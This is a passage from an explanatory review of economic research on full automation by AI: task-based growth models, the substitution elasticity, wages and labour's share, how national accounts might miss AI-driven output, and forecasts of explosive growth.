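While half the economy still depends on people, total output depends little on whether the factor *m* by which machines multiply task output is 10 or 1,000. The difference becomes large as the last tasks are automated. Automating the last 0.1% of tasks, measured by original spending, raises output by about 1% if *m* is 10 but doubles it if *m* is 1,000. Half of the total increase in output comes from automating the last 1/(*m* + 1) of original spending, which is 9% for *m* = 10 and 0.1% for *m* = 1,000.

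The model can therefore produce a jump at the threshold if the last task is a weak link and machines are already far more productive than people when they take it over. There would be warning of such a jump, because a task can't add much to output at once unless people are spending a lot on it just beforehand. The last 0.1% of tasks would by then account for half of all spending with *m* = 1,000, because everything else had become so cheap, but only 1% with *m* = 10. If human work has shrunk to 1% of spending by the time machines take it over, the immediate gain at σ = 0.5 is at most about 1%.

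These gains are one-off and assume that all other inputs stay fixed, so displaced workers are left idle. If people start out doing every task and can then move freely into the ones machines can't do, the exponent in the formula for infinitely productive machines rises from σ/(1 − σ) to 1/(1 − σ). At σ = 0.5, automating half the tasks then multiplies output by four instead of two, since each remaining task also gets twice as many workers. Free movement is a generous assumption, because a displaced programmer may not make a good nurse. The calculation also ignores the machines and research that a richer economy could pay for, so it doesn't show how fast output grows afterwards.

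### When machines are scarce

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy where machines may run short. In the model, one unit of capital does as much work as one person on any task that machines can do, and σ is below 1. As machines become able to do more tasks, the existing capital is spread across more of them. Eventually capital is as scarce as labour, and people go back to working alongside machines on tasks that machines can also do.

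With fixed amounts of capital and labour, output reaches its maximum when machines can do a fraction *K*/(*K* + *L*) of tasks. That fraction is half if there is as much capital as labour, and ten elevenths if there is ten times as much capital. Making machines capable of the remaining tasks, including the last, adds nothing to output because there are no spare machines to do them. Going from no automation to full automation doubles output in the first case and multiplies it by eleven in the second.

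Computing power could well be this scarce. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek's review of the growth literature (2023, updated 2025), roughly estimates that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. That would double the world's research workforce but add only about 0.3% to its total workforce of some 3.5 billion. The capacity of these chips has been doubling about every ten months. A general superintelligence that appeared suddenly could change research well before it changed total output, unless it got far more out of each chip than a brain-like program would. Physical work would also need robots.

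*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) describes two extreme transitions. If computing power is the limit, firms automate a task only when there are enough chips to make it worthwhile, and wages follow a continuous path. If algorithms are the limit, chips are plentiful and firms automate a task as soon as someone discovers how. Wages can then jump up or down, and people with a particular skill always suffer a sudden pay cut when firms automate the last task that needs it. Output would also jump, because the machine would already be much cheaper than the worker on the day it became usable.

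Jones and Tonetti prove a related result, that gradual automation changes the growth rate of productivity without causing a jump in its level. If the cost of using machines falls gradually, a firm switches from the worker to the machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have.

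The later gains can still be very large. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have missed at least 87% of their growth in total factor productivity up to 2023. They also estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. However, they used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated by each decade. If automation really went half as fast as those estimates, the minimum gap falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

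### Three long-run cases

In the long run, growth depends on whether people remain essential to any task. Jones and Tonetti distinguish three cases.

*Some tasks always need people.* Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will probably keep some work for decades, such as looking after a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. If 5% of tasks always needed people and machines became infinitely productive at the rest, output would rise 20-fold at σ = 0.5, or 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3. It would then grow only as fast as people improved at the remaining tasks, which is 0.5% a year in the model. A general superintelligence could do these tasks by definition, so people would keep them only if machines were too expensive, the law required a human or customers insisted on one.

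If machines take over every task within a finite time, output then becomes proportional to capital, *Y* = *BK*, where *B* is the yearly output of one unit of capital. Today, a factory owner who keeps adding machines without hiring anyone gains less and less from each one. Once machines can do everything, including making more machines, doubling capital doubles output. If the economy invests a fraction *v* of its output and capital wears out at a yearly rate *d*, the capital stock grows at a rate of *vB* − *d* a year, however few people work. If *B* also rises, growth keeps accelerating.

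Growth driven by capital alone doesn't have to be fast. Korinek and Suh set *B* at 0.5 and *d* at 10% and get growth of 18% a year, but by their formula households must save 56% of output to reach that rate. At the 20% investment rate that Jones and Tonetti use, the same values give no growth (0.2 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0). The prospect of high returns might persuade people to save more, but that is an additional assumption.

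Natural resources could also slow growth. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which land and other fixed resources earn 5% of income. After full automation, growth settles at 20 times the rate of technical progress, compared with about 1.5 times before. Fixed resources keep growth from accelerating indefinitely, but still allow the growth rate to rise more than tenfold. Trammell and Korinek don't expect resources to impose a hard limit soon, and point out that humanity uses energy at less than a five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface.

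*The human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.* Machines might take over 2% of the remaining human tasks every year, for example. In Korinek and Suh's model, if capital accumulates fast enough to keep up with automation, labour stays scarce and wages keep rising. If automation outpaces capital accumulation, the economy switches to growth driven by capital, even though people still have tasks that no machine can do.

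Jones and Tonetti's version of this case includes research, which machines gradually automate too. More output pays for more research, which improves machines and so raises output again. Growth eventually settles at a steady rate if the strength of this feedback is below 1, and explodes if it is above 1. The strength is 0.95 when they fit the model to American business as a whole and 2.06 when they fit it to the computer industry, so the historical estimates don't settle which outcome to expect.

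Growth is certain to switch to relying on capital alone only if machines take over every task, because any remaining scarce human work could limit what extra capital adds. It would be hard to tell early on which case the economy was in. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation of the whole business sector, the three paths look alike for decades.

In Restrepo's model, output could start growing in step with computing power before the last task is automated, once machines do all the "bottleneck" work. He calls work a bottleneck if output can't keep growing unless the supply of that work also grows or its value rises without limit. His likely examples include energy, science and logistics. All other work is "supplementary", which he suggests may include crafts, hospitality and the work of judges. If he is right about judges, human-only courts wouldn't slow the economy down. But they would if σ, the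 elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1 for all tasks, because every task is then a bottleneck. The outcome depends on how much a much richer society would pay for another human judge.

### Wages and labour's share

In nearly all models, full automation would greatly reduce labour's share of income. The models differ in their predictions for wages, which depend on both that share and total output.

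Korinek and Suh find that wages first rise with automation and then fall. One of their examples has ten times as much capital as labour and σ = 0.2. When machines can do 83% of tasks, output is 8.6 times what it would be without automation, and workers receive 78% of it. When machines can do 91%, output is 11 times what it would be without automation, only 28% more than at 83%, but wages have dropped by about 85% and workers receive 9% of output. In an economy like this, the labour share would be a much better indicator of approaching full automation than output.

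When wages fall depends on how fast capital accumulates. If the capital stock could adjust instantly, wages would rise until machines took over the last task, then fall in a single step. Wages can also recover after a collapse. In one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, a burst of automation makes labour abundant, but a long tail of human tasks remains, and wages rise again once enough capital has accumulated.

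In Restrepo's model, once machines do all the bottleneck work, a person competing with them earns the value of the computing power needed to replace them. That wage stays above zero because chips have other uses. Labour's share of income still tends to zero, because computing power keeps growing while the amount needed to replace everyone doesn't. Restrepo also proves that total wages end up no lower than before AGI. If they were lower, a group of workers could raise total output by returning to the old way of producing things, which is impossible if the economy already uses its resources efficiently.

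This is consistent with Korinek and Suh's result because the two models use different starting points. The economy "before AGI" in Restrepo's proof has no computing power. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, wages after full automation are the same as in an economy with no automation, and they are low only compared with the wages that partial automation had made possible. Restrepo's guarantee therefore allows a large fall from today's wages. It also fails if other resources, such as land, are scarce, because workers who went off on their own would have to compete for them.

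In a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Trammell shows that wages can rise while labour's share of income falls towards zero. Suppose that people and machines are good but imperfect substitutes, and that output is *Y* = (√*K* + √*L*)². With one unit of labour (*L*) and 100 of capital (*K*), the wage is 11 and labour's share is 9%. With 10,000 units of capital, the wage is 101 and labour's share is 1%. If robots were perfect substitutes for people, adding them would be like the immigration of workers with the same skills as the locals. Wages needn't change as long as capital and everything else grow in proportion.

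Trammell gives two main reasons why wages might fall. Each additional robot may leave less land and fewer raw materials for everyone else. Investors may also stop paying for the tools that make people productive, because the same money earns more in factories that need no workers. He also objects that the data don't determine where wages would settle in Korinek and Suh's calculation. Another equally reasonable way of extending today's production function to full automation could give a much higher or lower wage, and he says he confirmed with Korinek that their choice has no particular justification. The fall in labour's share is therefore a much firmer prediction than any wage level.

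New kinds of work may not protect labour's share for long. As Trammell and Korinek point out, technology has so far created new human tasks while automating old ones, but people have a limited set of mental and physical abilities. Once machines have all of them, they can do the new tasks too. People may still pay for a human priest, athlete or childminder because the person is human. Horses offer some precedent, since total spending on them, adjusted for inflation, hasn't gone to zero even though motor vehicles took over most of their work.

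### The evidence on σ

The gains in output are very sensitive to σ. Infinite productivity in a third of the economy raises output by about 18% at σ = 0.3, but by a factor of 3.4 at σ = 0.75. At σ = 1 or above, the gain has no limit.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) cites the history of computers as evidence of weak links. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

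Spending data also suggest that σ is not above 1. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of American business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. If σ were above 1, the share should have risen sharply as computing became cheaper. Income shares are convenient evidence because they don't depend on how statisticians adjust prices for improvements in computers.

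However, if σ were very low and computers had kept doing the same tasks, their share should have fallen much further. Suppose computers had come to do a thousand times more of those tasks relative to GDP. At σ = 0.5, their share would have dropped to a thousandth of its earlier level. Jones and Tonetti attribute the smaller fall to firms finding new tasks for computers. That is plausible, but a σ of 0.95 with no new tasks would also turn 4.3% into 3.0%. The computer share is therefore good evidence that σ is below 1, but not of how far below.

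Studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital are more helpful on this point. Jones and Tonetti cite a literature review that settles on an elasticity of 0.3 and individual studies with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these as upper limits for σ, since firms can also respond to higher wages by automating more tasks. Together with the computer data, these estimates are fairly strong evidence that σ has been well below 1. But all of this evidence comes from economies in which people still did much of the essential work, so applying it to the last 0.1% of tasks is a long extrapolation.

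Low estimates of this kind also don't rule out a sharp change at full automation, because they measure substitution between people and machines. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, models a job with several essential steps. As long as one step needs a person, better machines make that person more valuable. Once machines can do every step, they compete with the person. So people and machines can go from complements to substitutes even if σ between the steps stays the same.

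Critics have a more basic objection that a new process may remove the need for an old task. The closest examples in Growiec's paper are photography and bookselling. Kodak employed nearly 145,300 people at its peak and gradually automated parts of its business. Instagram, founded by a team of fifteen, sold for over a billion dollars two years later. The remaining work in film laboratories did not have to be automated, because people sharing pictures on their phones had no use for film. Growiec gives a similar account of Amazon and the bookshop chain Borders, but he exaggerates in describing Amazon's service as free of human input. Amazon made the shops unnecessary, but other weak links remain because people still pack and deliver many of the books.

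Jones and Tonetti deal with this by treating new processes as better ways of doing old tasks. In their model, tilling soil by hand, with an ox and plough, or with a satellite-guided tractor is all the same task. This works if tasks are defined broadly enough that sharing a picture is a task and developing film is one way to do it. But σ for such broad tasks may differ from σ for the steps in today's jobs, and a job that looks like a permanent weak link may disappear along with the process it belongs to.

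*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) criticises how Jones and Tonetti's model treats innovation. In the model, new ideas raise productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real firms would direct research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. The essay also suggests adding "digital workers" as a separate input that grows with investment in AI, and doubts that relationships estimated from past decades will hold under advanced AI. It concedes that such extensions are much easier to propose than to build. Directed research and digital workers would shorten the time each task remains a bottleneck, so growth could speed up much sooner than in the model. But as long as an essential task still depended on humans, it would limit the gains from extra output elsewhere.

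## National accounts: whether GDP would record the change

Growth models treat output as a single quantity, but statisticians have to calculate it from many goods and services whose prices change at different rates. Their method affects how much of a leap in technology appears in GDP.

### Chained growth and old prices

Real GDP growth is roughly an average of the growth in each good's quantity, weighted by that good's share of spending:

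growth = Σ *sᵢgᵢ*

Here *sᵢ* is the share of spending that goes to good *i*, and *gᵢ* is the growth in its quantity. If food takes 20% of spending and its output grows by 5%, food adds one percentage point to growth. Statisticians update the shares every year and multiply the yearly results together, which they call chaining.

Before the United States adopted chaining in 1996, its statisticians valued every year's output at the prices of one base year, and the measured growth rate could depend heavily on which year they chose. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculates that the American economy grew in 1998 by 4.5% at 1995 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices. Computing power was very expensive in 1970, so the computers of 1998 have a very high value at 1970 prices.

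The San Francisco Fed's *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* (2002) describes an economy that always spends half its money on computers and half on oranges. Computer output grows by 10% a year and orange output stays the same. Chain-weighted growth is 5% every year, but growth measured at the first year's prices rises gradually from 5% towards 10%, even though each good's growth rate and share of spending stay constant.

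AI could make some goods so abundant that people spend much less on them. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of computing and 100 haircuts, each priced at $1. The number of haircuts and their price stay the same. Computing output doubles every year, and each doubling cuts the unit price by three quarters, as happens when σ is 0.5.

| Year | Computing output | Price per unit | Share of spending | Growth at year-0 prices | Chained growth |
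|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $1 | 50% | | |
| 1 | 200 | 25¢ | 33% | 50% | 34% |
| 2 | 400 | 6.3¢ | 20% | 67% | 22% |
| 3 | 800 | 1.6¢ | 11% | 80% | 13% |
| 5 | 3,200 | 0.1¢ | 3% | 94% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 102,400 | 0.0001¢ | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.1% |

The chained figures use the American method, which takes the geometric mean of growth at last year's prices and growth at this year's. In year 1, output rises by 50% at the old prices (from $200 to $300) and by 20% at the new ones (from $125 to $150), so chained growth is √(1.5 × 1.2) − 1 ≈ 34%.

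Over the ten years, computing output rises about a thousandfold. Real GDP rises 512-fold at year-0 prices, 0.1% at year-10 prices, and 2.1-fold when chained. If the price of computing had only halved with each doubling of output, computing would have stayed at 50% of spending and chained GDP would have risen 32-fold. Chained GDP does record the breakthrough, but almost all of the rise comes in the first few years, while people still spend a lot on computing.

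In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean*, John Wentworth is puzzled that American real GDP has grown only about sixfold since 1960, despite laptops, smartphones and the internet. He argues that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology hasn't transformed, because the transformed ones become cheap and lose their weight. He concludes that the smoothness of past GDP growth is no evidence that AI will advance smoothly. One commenter defends the weights, arguing that a transformed good keeps its weight if people still badly want more of it, because its price then falls slowly, and that it should lose weight otherwise. Wentworth replies that he isn't using GDP to measure welfare, so his argument doesn't depend on whether the weights are fair.

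Wentworth is right that a smooth GDP curve can hide a sudden advance in a good that makes up a small share of spending. But GDP may not stay smooth if the advance affects goods that make up half of all spending, as the 34% growth in year 1 shows. An AI that could suddenly do most human work would be the second kind of advance.

### Trammell's new-goods argument

Economists who expect slow growth after great advances in AI usually point to bottleneck tasks that still need people. Trammell argues that measured growth could be slow even if machines did everything, because new technology also creates new goods, and spending may move to goods whose output grows slowly.

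*The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025) gives an example with two goods, in which people consume everything immediately. Each person's satisfaction is log(*x₁*) + *x₂*, where *x₁* and *x₂* are the amounts of the two goods. Each extra unit of good 1 therefore adds less satisfaction than the one before, while each extra unit of good 2 always adds the same amount.

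At first only good 1 exists, and its output grows by 2% a year until each person has one unit. Then a breakthrough automates all production and makes good 2 possible. For the next 14 years, productivity in both goods grows by 30% a year, compounded continuously. People already have enough of good 1, so all the extra capacity goes into good 2, and by year 14 each person has 1 unit of good 1 and about 66 of good 2. After that, productivity in good 1 doubles every year, while productivity in good 2 stays constant. The price of good 1 halves each time its quantity doubles, so its share of spending stays at 1/67. GDP therefore grows by 100%/67, or 1.5% a year, which is less than the 2% before the breakthrough. Without good 2, measured growth would have been 100% a year, even though everyone would have been worse off.

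The example is a weaker objection to using GDP as an indicator than it first seems, because GDP still clearly shows the arrival of full automation. Measured growth jumps from 2% to 30% at that moment and stays there for 14 years, by which time GDP is 67 times as large. GDP misses only the later acceleration in good 1, and only because good 2 by then accounts for more than 98% of spending.

Trammell's second model, "Hyperbolic goods, exponential GDP", doesn't have this initial burst. The output of every good accelerates until the good is free and unlimited, but GDP grows at a constant rate. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, works through a version with an endless series of goods, each becoming free a little later than the one before. Any one good can give only limited satisfaction. People spend nothing on goods that are already free, little on those that are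 nearly free, and nothing on those that are still too expensive. The table uses his formulas, with his unit of time set at a century.

| Years until the good is free | Units bought | Spending, relative to the average good | Yearly growth in quantity | Spending × growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 10.5% | 4% |
| 50 | 0.7 | 1.39 | 2.9% | 4% |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.92 | 4.3% | 4% |
| 1 | 4.6 | 0.18 | 22% | 4% |
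| 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.03 | 145% | 4% |

In Trammell's example, as a good's growth explodes, its share of spending shrinks in exact proportion, so GDP always grows by 4% a year. He compares the goods to books: anyone can open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. He tentatively suggests that something similar helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady.

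However, this model doesn't show that technology as a whole can speed up without affecting GDP. If AI brought forward the date each good becomes free, so that the whole sequence ran ten times faster, measured growth would also rise tenfold, to 40% a year. For growth to stay the same, AI has to change which goods people get, as well as how soon they get them.

Trammell suggests two ways this could happen. First, research could be spread more thinly. Suppose each good's output grows by 5% a year if researchers work on one good, by 2.5% if they divide their time between two, and so on. An AI that did ten times as much research, but spread it over twenty times as many goods, would halve measured growth. Second, producers learn by doing, so output of a new and expensive good may at first grow more slowly than output of an established one.

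Chained GDP consistently measures what people get from their consumption only if everyone has the same tastes and would divide a large budget in the same proportions as a small one. This condition fails in practice, since the rich spend a smaller share of their income on food. As a result, GDP depends on the order of events. In another of Trammell's examples, food output grows by 5% a year until someone invents string quartets, whose output grows by only 1%. Spending moves to quartets and GDP growth falls towards 1%. If the quartets then disappear, GDP falls and ends up lower than if they had never existed, even though people have the same amount of food.

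### Objections to the argument

Jess Riedel, commenting on the 2025 post, objects that neither automation nor new goods cause the slowdown. Riedel changes the example so that good 2 was always available but people didn't want it until they had enough of good 1. If productivity grows 5% a year in good 1 and 1% in good 2, GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1% without any automation. Automation that tripled both rates would raise long-run growth from 1% to 3%. On this view, the slowdown comes from people's tastes, and there is no particular reason for it to coincide with AI.

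Riedel also objects to the definition of automation. The word normally means making a good more cheaply when people could already make it, at least in small amounts. In Trammell's example, automation also creates a good that nobody could make before. Riedel asks what people could never produce without full automation, however long they had, and can think only of contrived cases, such as a hand-made painting of an otherwise fully automated economy.

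Trammell accepts much of this. He agrees that with good 2 always available, his effect is basically Baumol's cost disease, and he changed the title of the post to mention new goods. But he doesn't think the timing would be a coincidence, because the advances that automate existing production would probably also make new products possible. At 30% growth, the economy would soon be several orders of magnitude larger, and a shift in tastes would only have to happen at some point during that growth. Even so, he would be surprised if new goods alone cancelled out the effect of automation, and he notes that they could also raise growth if their output grew faster than average.

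Riedel seems right that automation alone is no reason to expect a slowdown. But Trammell's argument shows that one is possible, and past tastes are a poor guide to what people would buy with a thousand times today's income.

Trammell's examples leave out investment, which official GDP includes. If a fifth of all spending goes on new robots and the number built doubles every year, robots alone add about 20 percentage points to annual growth. Measured growth would stay low only if the share of spending on investment collapsed, or if investors also kept switching to new kinds of machines whose output grew slowly. Slow measured growth therefore seems less likely while machines are multiplying than after they have become plentiful.

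Trammell takes fast growth seriously. In his 2026 essay, he gives a chance of about one in three that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human contact, will permanently hold back GDP before its growth rate rises more than tenfold. If that doesn't happen, the middle half of his distribution for peak growth runs from ten times today's rate to a trillion times. Together, these estimates imply about an even chance that growth never exceeds ten times its current rate.

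### Output that the accounts miss

Statisticians don't record every quantity and price perfectly, but Trammell's problem would remain even if they did. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) note in *Making AI Count* that in May 2025 OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and an estimated 400 million weekly users. National accounts record no household spending on the free versions. One remedy is to survey people on how much money they would accept to give up a free service for a while. Trammell thinks such surveys, if perfect, would solve the usual problem of valuing new goods, but not the problem in his own examples.

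Rapid improvements in quality are another problem, because statisticians calculating real output have to decide how much of a change in spending reflects a better product. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that the price of a given amount of AI-generated text, at a fixed level of ability, falls by about 97% a year. Answers also get about 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of a given result falls by slightly less, about 94%. Official adjustments are much smaller, and even in fast-moving fields like semiconductors a fall of 20–30% a year is exceptional.

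AI's output is also hard to see in GDP because much of it goes to other producers. If a drug company buys $1 million of AI analysis and sells $10 million of drugs, GDP includes only the $10 million, since the price of the drugs already includes the analysis. AI systems could therefore produce more and more for one another without adding to GDP until someone bought a final product or the work counted as investment. If the systems belonged to the same firm, there might be no sale to record.

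Korinek and McKelvey propose a separate "AI GDP", which treats the American AI sector as if it were an island that imports electricity and human labour, exports AI services, and invests in training new models. They estimate that its GDP in 2025 was about $250 billion, similar to the revenue of American passenger airlines. It had grown by about 145% in a year in money terms, but by more than 2,600% after adjusting for quality.

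The second figure should be read with caution. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) objects that a 2,000% rise in quality-adjusted output needn't mean a 2,000% rise in value to users, who may gain little from extra speed and power beyond some point. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that their quality adjustment relies on benchmarks, whose link to economic value is uncertain. Their AI GDP for 2025 is $31 trillion in 2023 dollars, about as much as the entire American economy, so it makes little sense as a measure of the sector's size. They calculate that if all the quality improvements had passed into final products, American growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. They present this as an upper bound and don't claim that the accounts are missing that much today.

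Korinek and McKelvey think the gap could matter more later. Better computer chips and free internet services still depended on people to use them, which limited how much growth the accounts could miss. AI that replaces workers removes that limit. Its price would start to depend on the wages of the people it replaces as well as on the price of last year's AI, and might stop falling so fast. Spending on AI would then grow nearly as fast as the quantity of AI output, and they think the growth could appear in GDP abruptly, even if AI capacity kept growing at its old pace.

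Some gains could even lower GDP. Coyle and Poquiz cite chatbots that assess patients accurately and AI that speeds up legal work. Patients and clients get the same result or a better one but buy fewer hours of professional time, so recorded output may fall. Measuring public services poses a similar problem because statisticians often value them by what they cost to provide. If AI halved the cost of running a benefits office without changing the service, the office's measured output could fall too.

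### Substitutes for GDP

Output at fixed prices would be the measure most likely to show explosive growth, but it would also give false alarms. Riedel points out that a transistor cost about $1,000 in 1949 and that the world now makes almost 10²¹ of them a year. At 1949 prices, they would be worth a trillion trillion dollars. Trammell imagines that someone finds a cheap way to make caviar and builds a car that runs on it. GDP at this year's prices might then rise enormously without the world looking very different. The opposite approach is to count how many copies of today's basket of goods the economy could make. Riedel notes that this number would eventually grow only as fast as productivity in the slowest-improving good in the basket, so it could grow slowly even if everything else were transformed.

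Energy use has the advantage of being a physical quantity that doesn't depend on prices. It would probably rise faster if machines began to build large numbers of factories and other machines. Coyle and Poquiz recommend electricity output as a useful sign of AI use for now. But energy use can miss gains in efficiency. In Korinek and McKelvey's estimates for 2025, American AI computing capacity more than tripled while its electricity bill only doubled. A general superintelligence that did more with the same power stations would not raise measured energy use.

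Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, try to measure welfare directly from what people will pay to avoid a risk of death. If workers demand an extra $1,370 a year to accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, economists put the value of a statistical life at $13.7 million, the latest official American figure. People pay more for safety when their lives are better, but also when they are richer and miss each dollar less. Trammell and Jones use interest rates to separate the two effects:

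growth in lifetime welfare = growth in the value of a statistical life + *ρ* − *i*

Here *i* is the interest rate and *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future, assumed to be 1% a year. From 1940 to 2024, the value of a statistical life in the United States rose by 6.0% a year and the interest rate averaged 4.7%, so welfare grew by 2.3% a year, or about sevenfold. A standard calculation from consumption gives only a doubling. The new measure includes new goods, better quality and things that have no price, such as freedom. It is fragile, because an error of one percentage point in any of the three terms changes the result by one point. For 1980 to 2024, the measure implies that welfare fell by 0.5% a year.

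This measure might jump well before the threshold, because lifetime welfare depends on what people expect. News that made a much better future seem likely would raise it at once, and news of danger would lower it. It would also be harder to calculate after full automation, because many estimates of the value of a statistical life come from the extra pay in dangerous jobs, and there might be few such jobs left.

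Physical production capacity is the measure most closely tied to full automation. Under full automation, the number of machines would grow at a rate that depends on investment and on how fast machines can build copies of themselves. Trammell notes that some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, which suggests that the limit on this rate is not low. The number of machines would not jump on the day people ceased to be necessary, but its growth rate would rise if a shortage of human labour had been holding construction back. Analysts could see the change even if new goods kept GDP growth low, but they would have to count factories, robots and chips, and decide how to compare one year's machines with the next year's.

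## Simulations, forecasts and bets on faster growth

Most forecasts of very fast growth depend on a feedback loop. Automation raises output, a richer economy funds more research, and the new ideas help automate more tasks. Growth may rise gradually or explosively, depending on how much additional output each gain in output generates through this loop.

### The research loop

Jones and Tonetti add this loop to their task model, in which a low σ means scarce tasks hold output back. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research. Ideas get harder to find as they accumulate, so a 1% increase in output eventually yields only a third of a percent more ideas. A 1% increase in ideas makes machines 4.1% more productive at their tasks, but makes people only 0.5% more productive. Firms respond by automating more tasks and buying more machines, and output per person ends up about 2.9% higher.

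An initial 1% rise in output therefore leads to a further rise of

⅓ × (0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13) ≈ 0.95%,

where 0.57 is the ratio of capital's share of income to labour's. The extra 0.95% pays for more research and leads to another 0.90%, and so on. Because the gains shrink each time, they add up to a finite total, about twenty times the first one. If the loop returned more than it received, each gain would be larger than the last and growth would explode. The condition for explosive growth is therefore that the strength of the loop, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ, is above 1. American business as a whole, at 0.95, falls just short of this, while the computer industry, at 2.06, is far above it.

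A value of 0.95 is too close to 1 for comfort. In the long run, output per person grows at Φ/(1 − Φ) times the growth rate of the population. If the population grows by 1% a year, a strength of 0.95 gives growth of 19% a year, while 0.90 gives only 9%. The result also depends heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti offer an approximation,

Φ ≈ (0.5% + *x*/(1 − σ)) / 3%,

where *x* is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. For American business *x* is 1.7%, and σ = 0.3 gives a strength of about 1. Raising σ to 0.5 and leaving everything else alone gives 1.3, which is well into explosive territory. Both values of σ are within the range that economists find plausible.

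### Two simulated futures

In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, growth rises from 2% a year to about 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of American business. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than with steady growth.

They run this simulation once for each of their three long-run cases. The three growth paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years. Growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year if people always keep 3% of tasks, approaches 19% if the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and explodes if machines take over every task.

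This makes GDP a poor warning sign. In 2075, a statistician would see growth half a percentage point above today's and could not tell from it which of the three futures was coming. Even that increase would be hard to notice, since it would build up over five decades of recessions and recoveries. The result is partly due to the design of the simulations. The three runs share the same history and differ only in how the last tasks turn out, so they have to agree until those tasks matter. But the real economy could be in the same position, because past growth contains little information about tasks that nobody has yet tried to automate.

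Change comes much faster if the whole economy behaves like the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Weak links delay this explosion until around 40 years after the start of the simulation, compared with about 23 years in a simple formula that ignores them. In this scenario, GDP would show decades in advance that something unusual was happening, but not whether machines would take over the last task.

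In both simulations, growth speeds up before full automation but explodes only once the last weak links are gone or nearly gone. Slides that Jones presented in May 2026, about a month after the paper, show growth of 13% in 2040 for the fast case, up from the paper's figure of just under 10%. The fast case starts at about double America's usual growth rate, so it illustrates what rapid automation could do and doesn't describe the economy of the early 2020s. Neither simulation can test for a sudden jump, because firms in the model switch to machines exactly when the costs are equal.

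### Models that expect faster change

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy starts from the development of AI instead of the history of automation. He estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. He calculates that AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

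Davidson measures AI progress in "effective compute", the computing power used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. His best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much as AI able to do 20% of them, but he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. If effective compute triples every year, it takes about eight years to grow 10,000-fold. Modeling investment and its bottlenecks more carefully lengthens this to twelve years. When Davidson also lets AI do part of the research and raise output along the way, it falls to five. Across many runs of the model with randomly varied inputs, the median is about three years. A tenth of the runs take less than 10 months and a tenth more than 12 years.

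In Davidson's model, GDP growth speeds up while AI is progressing from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. The length of this transition depends mainly on how much more effective compute the remaining tasks are assumed to require. If they are only slightly harder than the first 20%, developers can get most of the way just by spending more on chips, and the transition might take months. The model leaves out delays between developing a system and using it, so it is a better guide to capability than to measured output. Davidson guesses that going from actual use in 20% of tasks to use in nearly all of them would take around ten years, even with AI that does what its users want.

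Investors have a larger role in Epoch AI's GATE model, which Potlogea and Ho (2025) discuss in *AI and explosive growth redux*. Investment in computing power lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output makes further investment worthwhile. Potlogea and Ho found that growth surges more easily in the model than they had expected, and that much more investment in AI is justified in the model than was being made at the time. The surge can begin before full automation, because workers can move to the tasks that still need them while the number of machines doing the other tasks grows. Its timing depends mainly on how much computing power it takes to automate each further task and how quickly investors can build it, and neither is well known.

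Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's 2023 review of the arguments, which Jones and Tonetti group with other work on AI that automates both goods and ideas, relies more on returns to scale. If an economy doubles its factories and its workers, output roughly doubles. If it also doubles its researchers, the factories get better too, so output more than doubles. In modern economies, greater wealth doesn't by itself increase the population, which has prevented runaway growth. But the number of AI workers could grow as fast as the economy can build chips and robots. Growth would then take off as AI became a broad substitute for human labour, at or shortly before full automation. This assumes that no other scarce input, such as energy or regulatory approval, limits growth instead.

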